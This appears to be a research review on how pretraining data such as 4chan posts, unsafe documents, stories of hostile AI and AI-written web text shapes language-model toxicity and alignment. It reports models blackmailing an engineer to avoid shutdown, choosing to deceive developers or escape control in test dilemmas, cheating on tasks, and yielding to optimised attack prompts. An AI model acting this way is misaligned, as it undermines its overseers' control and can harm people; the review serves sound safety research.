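Strong steering left the 4chan model producing very little toxic text but made it much worse at predicting text. A loss of 2.62 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 7%, and a loss of 3.23 means about 4%. Comparing models with similar losses is therefore fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the 2.88 of the other model with strong steering. It was much less toxic than that model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, which raised the loss by almost nothing, the 4chan model was less toxic on both.

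The benefit also stopped growing as the team added more 4chan text:

| Share of 4chan text | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen after supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
| ToxiGen after DPO | 38.9 | 33.9 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts after DPO | 29.7 | 19.9 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 16.0 |

With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose again above that, though it stayed below the level of the model trained without 4chan text. Li and colleagues don't explain why it rose. Perhaps the model's representation of toxicity stops improving at some point while its tendency to write toxic text keeps growing. They describe 25% as deliberately exaggerated and expect the best share to differ for other models.

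The result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the worry, that more hostile training text makes an assistant more hostile. For three reasons, I don't think it shows that developers should add hateful text to their training data.

Posts from 4chan are easy to recognise as the work of one kind of speaker, which may be why DPO suppresses their style so easily. Contempt scattered through ordinary help forums might be harder to isolate, but the experiment did not test this.

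The second is that anyone who gets past the post-training can still reach the abusive text. Li and colleagues cite research which found that such training bypasses the parts of a model that produce toxic text without removing them. They also attacked their models with prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time whether or not the model had trained on 4chan. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the other. The test used 200 prompts, so the 7.5-point difference could easily be chance.

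The third is that the 4chan models trained on more text, because the team added the posts to a fixed amount of C4. Comparing them with models trained on the same amount of extra harmless forum text would have shown whether the hostility itself caused the difference.

### Removing or rewriting unsafe text

Maini and colleagues also found that simply removing the bad text can backfire. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, gave them all the same safety training, and then finetuned them on school mathematics problems. This finetuning is unrelated to safety but often weakens it. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

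| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored as completely safe | 43.8% |
| Safe documents, plus milder unsafe ones rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags marking unsafe text | about 8% |

Before the mathematics training, the models almost never complied with harmful requests, so a developer who tested them only at that stage would have seen no difference between them. In the base models, however, harmful requests succeeded 44% of the time with ordinary training and 11% of the time with the full set of changes.

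For the last row of the table, the team put tags in the unsafe documents and then generated text with a method that discards continuations likely to lead to a tag. When they introduced the tags only after pretraining, about 30% of the requests succeeded. Korbak and colleagues, using a model less than a tenth of the size, had also found that tags worked better when used throughout training.

These experiments changed much more than the amount of hostile text. The team generated over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, and the source text wasn't always hostile. In one example, the original page was a caption for a historical postcard of a lynching, and it documented the crime without praising it. The new version was a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The improvement in the third row could come from the added explanations as easily as from the removal of harmful text.

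*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when the rewritten text and refusals first appeared in training. The models were the same size as before and trained on 600 billion tokens. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models trained only on safe documents for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, then got the rewritten material. The least safe one trained only on safe documents throughout.

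This gives limited support to the earlier finding that safe text alone isn't enough. The study had no model trained on unfiltered text, so it can't confirm that filtering is worse than doing nothing, and the two teams share most of their members. Sam and colleagues also found that in models that received the rewritten material earlier, internal activity separated safe from harmful text more cleanly. This fits Li and colleagues' idea that a model handles a danger better when it represents the danger clearly.

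In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model detoxify a collection of hate speech by rewriting it, keeping as much of the meaning as possible. They then used the rewritten text to finetune models that had already been pretrained. GPT2-XL's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 42% to 18%. The method is useful to someone who has to train on an abusive collection, but the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of small amounts of hatred in a large general corpus.

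The end of pretraining may matter more than its share of the tokens suggests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) replaced web text with safety text in the last 500 million tokens, then gave all the models the same post-training. With the safety text, a measure of how much refusals eroded was 7.2 instead of 11.8 on one set of harmful requests and 35.7 instead of 51.2 on another. A single pass through the 219 million tokens of safety text had nearly the same effect, so repetition doesn't explain the result.

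### Adding reflections to harmful documents

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, published in August 2026, is the largest of these experiments. The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3. A classifier marked documents containing 5.5% of the tokens as harmful, and the team treated them in different ways:

- One model trained on everything.
- A filtered model could see the harmful documents as context but did not learn to predict them.
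- The annotated models trained on the harmful documents along with short reflections, in which an assistant comments on the text in the light of a written list of values (a constitution). An equal amount of harmless text also got reflections.

The reflections made up only about 0.55% of the training text. Some models got them throughout pretraining, and others only in midtraining. All the models then had the same post-training.

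The team tested the models on dilemmas in which an AI can choose a risky action. In one, the AI finds that someone has faked the results of a life-saving drug trial and must either report this or hide it to keep the drug available. The model with reflections throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in its choices, while learning and creativity ranked highest for both the filtered and unfiltered models. Filtering brought no comparable improvement on the dilemmas, and the filtered model was easier to trick into harmful answers than any of the annotated models.

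This is weak evidence about removing hostility, because most of the documents the classifier marked as severely harmful were false alarms, such as keyword lists and chemical safety sheets.

In a smaller but more informative test, the team trained a model on the reflections but not on the harmful documents themselves. Its score for following the constitution fell almost to that of a model with no reflections. Learning to predict the harmful text seems to have been part of what made the reflections work.

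The benefit also depended on the size of the experiment. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage on the dilemmas was about 2 points instead of 18. Li and colleagues used an even smaller model and about a fifth as much text, so their experiment could have missed effects on values that appear only in larger models.

The models improved on the dilemmas only when the post-training answers were written in the voice of the same reflective assistant. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened every model's values, but the models trained with reflections from the start kept their lead. Resistance to harmful requests weakened more. On a simple test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing 5% safety examples into the chemistry lessons brought it back to about 2%.

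### Very small amounts

The smallest share of 4chan text that Li and colleagues added was 5%, more than ten times the estimated share of web pages that promote hatred or violence. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested much smaller amounts of planted text, but that text expressed opinions rather than hostility. It consisted of public discussions that favoured one of two named things, and the study measured how often models then preferred the favoured one.

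| Planted share of tokens | 0% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| After supervised finetuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |

These figures are for a model with 65 million parameters. Planted text making up one token in 10,000 shifted its preference by nearly ten points. Each tenfold increase in the planted text increased the shift by much less than tenfold, so halving such text might achieve little.

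Finetuning removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, compared with less than 15% in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Hateful pages might have less influence than the planted discussions, because they attack many different targets while the discussions all promoted the same preference. The two cases would be more alike if hatred of different groups teaches a model one general pattern.

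### Junk posts and personality tests

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, came closer to measuring attitudes by giving their models a personality questionnaire. They took four finished chat models with up to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on about a million tokens of Twitter posts. "Junk" posts were short and very popular, and the others were long posts that nobody had liked or shared. They then gave the models a short round of instruction training. The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B on a scale of 0 to 100.

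| Share of junk | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no posts | 2.2 | 33.5 | 75.6 |
| 0% | 39.7 | 21.9 | 75.3 |
| 20% | 39.3 | 21.8 | 75.0 |
| 50% | 29.4 | 24.0 | 68.0 |
| 80% | 74.1 | 28.3 | 66.8 |
| 100% | 75.7 | 47.0 | 64.3 |

Agreeableness fell steadily as the share of junk rose, but psychopathy dipped at 50% junk before jumping. About half of the total rise in psychopathy occurred even without any junk, after training on the long, unpopular posts, so something about the retraining itself must have caused that part.

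Xing and colleagues also defined junk by its content, such as clickbait and exaggerated claims. With that definition, a model trained entirely on junk scored higher on both agreeableness (82.0 against 70.6) and psychopathy (46.1 against 25.8) than one trained on none. A person would be unlikely to become both kinder and more callous, so it isn't clear what the questionnaire measures in a model. Neither definition of junk singles out hostile text, since a popular short post may just be a joke.

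### How behaviour changed with the amount

| Experiment | Parameters | What varied | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Up to 39% of C4 removed as toxic | Less toxic with stricter filtering | Toxic output not tested |
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | Tags on toxic sentences | Much less toxic | Not the focus |
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | 0–25% 4chan text | More toxic as the share rose to 20% | Less toxic, lowest at 10–15% with DPO |
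| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Unsafe text removed, rewritten or tagged | Safer with the full set of changes | Similar at first, different after mathematics training |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 3 billion | Harmful text filtered or annotated | Not the focus | Annotation helped more than filtering |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Up to 1.3 billion | 0.001–0.1% planted opinions | Stronger preference with more planted text | Same direction, much weaker |
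| Xing and colleagues | Up to 8 billion | 0–100% junk posts in further training | Not tested | Uneven changes in personality scores |

The most consistent result is that base models write more of a kind of text when they are trained on more of it. Post-training weakened this effect for planted opinions and reversed it for 4chan text. Only Li and colleagues found this reversal, at a single model size, so it is much less certain than the effect on base models.

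No experiment varied the share of hostile text between roughly 0.1% and 1%, the range that matters most for real corpora. Interpolating between the 0% and 5% results for 4chan would be risky, because the planted opinions had a disproportionately large effect at very small shares.

The outcomes these experiments measure are a bigger limitation. Offensive continuations and compliance with harmful requests are the main worry for a company running a chatbot, but neither is an attitude toward people. A model that helps someone write a phishing email may only be following instructions, and a model can refuse without caring about the victim. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closest to measuring an attitude, since some of its dilemmas put people's welfare at stake, but it did not vary hostility on its own. DPO might stop a model trained on 4chan from ever insulting anyone, and that model would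 score very well on the tests Li and colleagues used, even if it planned a reservoir without mentioning the four thousand people living in the valley.

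## Stories and discussion of AI systems hostile to humans

The experiments so far varied many kinds of abusive posts and unsafe documents. Stories and discussion of hostile AI systems are a much smaller class of text, but they might matter more than all of that material, because developers tell an assistant that it is an AI. If the model then predicts what an AI would do, a film script about a murderous computer could influence it more than many racist pamphlets.

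Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in a March 2025 essay that AI models trained on predictions that AIs will deceive people and resist being shut down could come to behave that way. This worry is known as self-fulfilling misalignment. A "misaligned" AI is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

Models can adopt behavior that their training text attributes to an AI. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When told that it was Latent's AI, the model replied in German. Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from the company's research, probably because it had trained on the published transcripts.

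### How often AI characters are hostile

Stat Significant's newsletter article *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a model to sort more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries. Nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films have an AI character, counting robots. The AI is a villain about half the time, a share that has hardly changed in seventy years. That would put a hostile AI in roughly 7% of recent mainstream films.

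A count of AI characters in films can't be converted into a share of web text. Film characters reach a training corpus through reviews, plot summaries and fan forums, so HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, presumably takes up far more text than a hundred forgotten robots. I know of no similar count for novels, news or a whole corpus.

The closest figure for a corpus comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, whose blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The filter left 453.5 billion of 500 billion tokens, so this is a share of tokens. It is not a count of villains, because the blocklist covers discussion of AI in general as well as hostile non-human characters. It flags a document in either of two cases:

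- The document contains any of about 220 terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models".
- The document contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous" or "kills".

The second rule would flag a review warning that a robot vacuum cleaner is dangerous near stairs. The blocklist actually flagged a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course but included a remark about genocidal conflict between intelligent species.

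The team accepted such false alarms to miss as little as possible. It had labelled 230 documents about misaligned AIs or other non-human beings in conflict with humans, and it designed the list to catch all of them while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The 9.30% figure therefore partly reflects that limit, and the share of text about hostile AIs must be lower, probably much lower.

### Models trained on good and bad AIs

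The same team, led by the group Geodesic Research, ran the first controlled test of self-fulfilling misalignment. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining:

- The unfiltered model trained on the text as it was.
- For the filtered model, the team replaced the flagged documents with more of the remaining text.
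- A third model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly, which added about 1% to the tokens.
- A fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus the same amount about AIs behaving well.

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 2,671 questions based on articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's goals.

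Other models then wrote about 2,800 documents per question in which an AI makes the bad choice, and about as many in which it makes the good one. These included news stories, research papers and film plots. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no documents written for them. The table shows how often the tested models chose the bad action, before and after they all received the same post-training.

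| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered, plus good AIs | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

In the base models, adding documents about good AIs worked much better than removing text about AI. The team points out that many of the added documents show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered training data contained very little about such situations.

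The harm from documents about bad AIs is less clear. The model that scored 51% was close to chance, since guessing between two options gives 50%. Adding the documents late gives stronger evidence. The team trained a copy of the unfiltered base model on an extra billion tokens, half of them from the documents about bad AIs. The copy then chose the bad action 74% of the time on the article questions and 68% on the textbook questions. The same amount of text about good AIs lowered both figures to about 1%.

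Guessing by position might also explain part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. Each pair of actions appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model favoured one position more than the other models did, which would have pulled its score toward 50%. The filter also removed neutral and friendly discussion of AI along with the AI villains, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the villains.

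The study has other limits:

- The team trained only one model per condition, at a cost of about $35,000 each, so it couldn't measure how much results vary by chance.
- The questions ask for a single letter. A model that picks the right letter might still act badly in a long task.
- The team built the added documents around the article questions. The textbook questions are a fairer test, but the same model wrote both sets.

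An AI could also make a bad choice in these scenarios without ill will toward people, since many of the questions are about deceiving developers or escaping their control. On a separate personality test, the added documents hardly changed the base models' scores for broad traits such as agreeableness. Documents about good AIs did lower the scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but post-training removed most of the differences.

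The team also added 5,219 stories based on public-domain books, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced bad choices much less than the targeted documents did. The team suggests this is because many of the stories' tokens describe scenery and other characters. The stories were also less like the test questions. If the first explanation is right, a novel about a murderous computer may have less influence per word than an essay explaining why an AI would deceive its makers.

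### What remained after post-training

After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs chose the bad action less often than the model trained on unfiltered data (27% compared with 35%). The team compares this with the 4chan experiment, in which post-training reduced toxicity more in models that had trained on abusive posts.

The effect of documents about bad AIs seems to depend on when the model sees them. When the team added them only in the extra billion tokens at the end of training, the post-trained model chose the bad action 46% of the time. Spreading about ten times as many through the whole of training had left the model better than the baseline. The team has no clear explanation for the difference.

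Telling the models that they were AIs tested the hypothesis more directly. The prompts behind the table's figures for post-trained models did not do this. When the instruction "You are an AI assistant" was added, the unfiltered model's rate of bad choices rose from 35% to 41% on the article questions and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions. The filtered model's rate rose by only about one point on each. We would expect this difference if telling a model that it is an AI makes it draw on its training text about AIs. But in that case the rate should also have risen for the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs, and it stayed at 27% and 19%.

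The good documents lowered the odds of a bad choice by about 3 bits in the base model, and about 1.8 bits of that remained after post-training. That is more than we would expect to remain if post-training far outweighs the influence of text about AI, as Evan Hubinger guessed.

However, this post-training was light by commercial standards, and its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking. A finished Olmo 3 model of similar size chose the bad action on 15% of the article questions, close to the 13% for the model trained with good documents. The comparison is loose because Olmo 3 trained on about ten times as much text, but it suggests that developers can get similar results without adding such documents.

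The team also tested whether later training would undo the effect. The first announcement of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that harmless further training pushed models back toward their earlier rates, but the later version of the paper did not find this after 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions. When the team instead finetuned the models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four gave broadly misaligned answers, and the documents about good AIs did not reliably prevent this.

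### Tests on larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment on a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, coding and similar problems, without any safety training that could hide the documents' effect.

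On the original two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. That order did not hold in more realistic tests. In chat, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The documents about good AIs helped more in a blackmail scenario, but those about bad AIs helped more in a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. When the models worked as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat, their average scores did not differ significantly.

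OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may make the idea of misalignment more salient, which could help a model learn good behaviour in later training. That would count against the theory of self-fulfilling misalignment, because stories about treacherous AIs would then help about as much as stories about loyal ones. But the documents totalled only 340 million tokens, and a larger amount or a different mix might have had more effect.

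*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a motive learned from documents survives later training, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. The documents described dispatchers who choose ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They contained no hostile AIs. The team then finetuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

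When the motives later conflicted, the largest model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. The team repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens of charter documents. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

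This result should be more reassuring to people who worry about science fiction than to people who hope to make AIs safe with good stories. If a few clear examples can override an expectation learned from documents, developers could presumably correct a bad expectation with little effort, as long as they know which situations to cover. When the examples leave the motive unclear, the documents can still determine it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, likewise found that two models with identical later finetuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended values they had been trained on beforehand.

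### Claude and the blackmail test

The best-known evidence comes from tests that Anthropic described in 2025, in which it gave AI models control of email and other tools in fictional companies. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behaviour in Claude 4. Safety training might have accidentally encouraged it, training for other skills might have done so, or safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving the model to fall back on expectations from pretraining. They attributed the behaviour largely to the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, without tools.

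One test supports the idea of a fallback. Researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in a story where an AI could sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved fairly often as Claude, but behaved much worse under randomly chosen names. Safety training seems to have attached good behaviour partly to the character named Claude.

The researchers then tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Misbehaviour fell significantly, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other test situations. In a larger experiment that used both stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, with a smaller model, the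 benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers.

These stories worked better than the ones about Huck's AI companion, perhaps because Anthropic's narrators explain why the AI acts as it does. But the models and tests also differed, and Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what makes such stories effective. They think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

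None of this shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. The researchers wrote only that Claude had "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, and they didn't train a model without it. Anthropic went further on X, where it said it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. The headline of Leistner's (2026) Euronews report, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, left out that this was only Anthropic's belief.

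Good stories reduced the blackmail, but this is weak evidence that bad stories caused it, because training on chats without any AI characters in a dilemma worked at least as well. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Average misbehaviour across three tests, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%.

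The evidence against the other two explanations is also incomplete. Part of Kutasov and colleagues' evidence is that misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning even in a model that hadn't read the added documents. But that run used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it could not show whether training for other skills had encouraged blackmail.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

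Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He noted that much of the misbehaviour researchers see in AIs closely matches what people predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, they may have been right for other reasons, or researchers may be finding only what they look for.

A science fiction writer who commented on the article argued that the predictions were correct. On this view, fictional AIs resist shutdown for the same reason real ones might, which is that an AI can't achieve its goals once it is switched off. Claude's written reasoning in the blackmail test fits this argument. Claude wrote that its goal was to serve American interests, that decommissioning would end its ability to do so, and that it therefore had to act. But a model imitating a fictional AI could write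 the same thing, so the transcript doesn't show which explanation is right.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AIs that turn against humans, so it has an interest in whether such stories make AIs hostile. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that they can, but argues that this usually happens only when the prophecy is extremely prominent in training and there is little later training against the behaviour. It cites a model that learned to cheat on its tasks from documents about cheating. The cheating fell steeply after every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour.

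The blackmail case meets the second condition, since Claude 4's safety training had hardly covered work with tools. It less clearly meets the first, because as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, nobody had added large numbers of stories about blackmailing AIs to Claude's training text. Either ordinary amounts of such text are enough to cause the behaviour when post-training leaves a gap, or the behaviour had another cause.

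The model's behavior might have come from stories about people. An employee who learns that he is about to lose his job, and that the man responsible is having an affair, could be a character in many thrillers. A model could learn from such stories what tends to happen next without having read about a hostile AI. Anthropic's test with different names doesn't rule this out, because the character was an AI under every name.

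Researchers could test whether stories about hostile AIs explain the blackmail by running the same scenario with a human employee in the AI's place. If the model made the human blackmail the engineer just as often, stories about AIs would not be needed to explain the behaviour. If it made only the AI do so, the stories would be a more likely cause, though the model might also have reasoned differently about shutdown than about losing a job. A stronger test would repeat the scenario on two capable models, one of them pretrained on text that left out hostile AIs but kept neutral and friendly discussion of AI. The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* was too crude to separate the two kinds of text, and the paper's models were too weak to carry out the blackmail task.

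## The growing share of AI-written text in web crawls

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, chatbots have written a growing share of the web. Most developers train their chatbots to be polite and helpful, so later models may be trained on politer web text than earlier ones were.

### Estimates from crawls and archives

The broadest estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimated that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text AI had written or edited. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on American government and university sites.

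That figure covers old pages as well as new ones. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers new pages alone, using monthly samples from the Internet Archive and the oldest saved copy of each page. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts whole sites on which AI wrote most of the prose. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports results from the company Graphite, which counted only articles and lists. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives one figure for all English pages and another for pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

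| Study | What it counted | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Earlier AI share | Latest AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text | Open Pangram, Binoculars | 4.5% of English-only pages (Open Pangram), then corrected for | About 2% (February 2023), 11% (January 2025) | 24% (August 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | Open Pangram | About 1% | About 1% (before ChatGPT) | 10% (July 2026) |
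| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | About 1% | | 35% (July 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Pangram v3 | None in tests on texts over 50 words | Near 0% (2022) | 35% (first half of 2025) |
| He and Govindan | New English sites written mostly by AI | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | 0.12% of sites | 2.0% (late 2022), 25.0% (early 2025) | 20.9% (first half of 2026) |
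| Graphite | New English articles | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks | 1.4–1.8% | 35.9% (late 2023), 48% (late 2024) | About half (since early 2025) |

Two of these studies ran Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl in the summer of 2026, but Bestvater's team found AI text on 10% of pages and Visokay's on 32.8%. Visokay's team left out pages with little text, which made up about 42% of crawled pages. Counting all of those as human would lower 32.8% to about 19%. The team also corrected for AI text that the detector misses, which was about a quarter of it in English tests. Also undoing that correction gives about 14%. The rest of the gap may come from the detector cut-offs, since Visokay's team used one that flags more pages.

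The 35% figure for newer pages is less certain than the 10% figure. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, points out that only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date. Those pages may not be typical.

### New pages and whole corpora

A training corpus usually pools many years of crawls, so its AI share is much lower than the share among new pages. DCLM's raw pool, which stops before 2023, probably contains only a small amount of AI text, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Visokay's estimates imply that if a developer took equal amounts of text from every month between January 2019 and August 2026, AI would have written or edited about 6% of the pages. They imply a share of more than 20% if the developer used only the 2026 crawls.

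Quality filters probably don't lower these shares much. The pages that He and Govindan judged had all passed Dolma's quality rules, so those rules clearly let a lot of AI prose through. The DCLM filter may even favour AI prose, because some of its reference texts came from GPT-4.

### When a detector's errors matter

Open Pangram is a small language model trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-written text. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, measures how improbable a passage is under one language model, then divides this by how improbable another model's predictions for the same passage are under the first model. A low score suggests AI, because AI text tends to be predictable. But human text that the models have memorised is predictable too, and He and Govindan's method wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible.

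Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text works poorly. *Represented but misread* (2026) calls chatbots weak and biased judges, although two of the chatbots it tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the AI messages themselves.

A detector's false alarms matter more when a smaller share of the text is AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 pages.

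| True AI share | AI pages flagged | Human pages flagged | Share of all pages flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (new articles) | 4,500 | 100 | 46% | 2% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 10.8% | 17% |
| 0.1% (before 2022) | 9 | 200 | 2.1% | 96% |

False positives from AI-text detectors hardly change the estimated share of AI-written text among new articles. In text from before 2022, nearly every flag is wrong, so a developer who deleted the flagged pages would lose human writing for almost no benefit.

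Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of AI text caught − false-alarm rate)

In the first row, this gives (0.46 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.50. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They measured false alarms on crawls from before 2022, assuming that almost nothing in them came from AI. Their cut-off had wrongly flagged 1% of human text in benchmark tests, but it flagged 4.5% of real English pages and 28.5% of real pages that mixed English with another language. Some of these errors seem to come from website templates.

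The correction depends on accurate error rates. Open Pangram detected only 36% of AI text in tests on languages other than English, so the estimate of 17.0% for pages without any English depends heavily on the correction. The second detector, Binoculars, was barely better than chance on the web pages, so the headline estimate of 24% relies mostly on Open Pangram.

Open detectors also increasingly miss text from newer models. When He and Govindan had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 write test sites, their method missed all of them. A commercial detector did much better on recent AI text, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The dip in their figures since early 2025 may therefore be due to newer models whose text Binoculars can't detect.

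### What AI-written pages are like

AI-written pages tend to sound cheerful. Dolezal and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the pages in their sample, and the average positive score was 0.70 for AI-written or AI-assisted sites and 0.34 for the others. The AI sites were also more similar to one another in meaning. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors.

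Some of the cheerfulness may come from advertising. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 79.6% of the AI-dominated sites in their crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of other sites. A plumber's home page is likely to sound upbeat whoever writes it, and the sentiment comparison did not match pages by type. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that results differ on whether it is more positive. One study found less fear and anger in AI-written news, while another found that AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones.

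Much of this text is presented as human writing. He and Govindan traced 18 sites on subjects such as eggs to a single advertising account. Together the sites have more than 290,000 posts, and each credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. A model trained on these pages could learn that ordinary food bloggers write like chatbots.

### Whether base models already act like assistants

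A base model trained on enough chatbot text might present itself as an AI assistant before any post-training. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) looked for signs of this in training text and in small models. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a 2020 corpus. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, or about 730 times in all, and more than 2,000 times per billion in the example dialogues used to post-train Olmo 2.

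The Olmo 2 base model with 1 billion parameters rarely generated first-person statements as an AI. When Šekrst prompted it with plain questions about its inner life, 0.8% of its continuations contained such statements. Most of them came when the prompt was a story about a chatbot. The base model generated about 6 passages in an AI's voice for every 100 that described an AI from outside. After post-training, it generated 195 for every 100.

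Results are similar for larger base models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested base models with 27 and 70 billion parameters and found that their version of the axis mainly represents helpful kinds of people. The axis's association with being an AI seems to come mostly from post-training.

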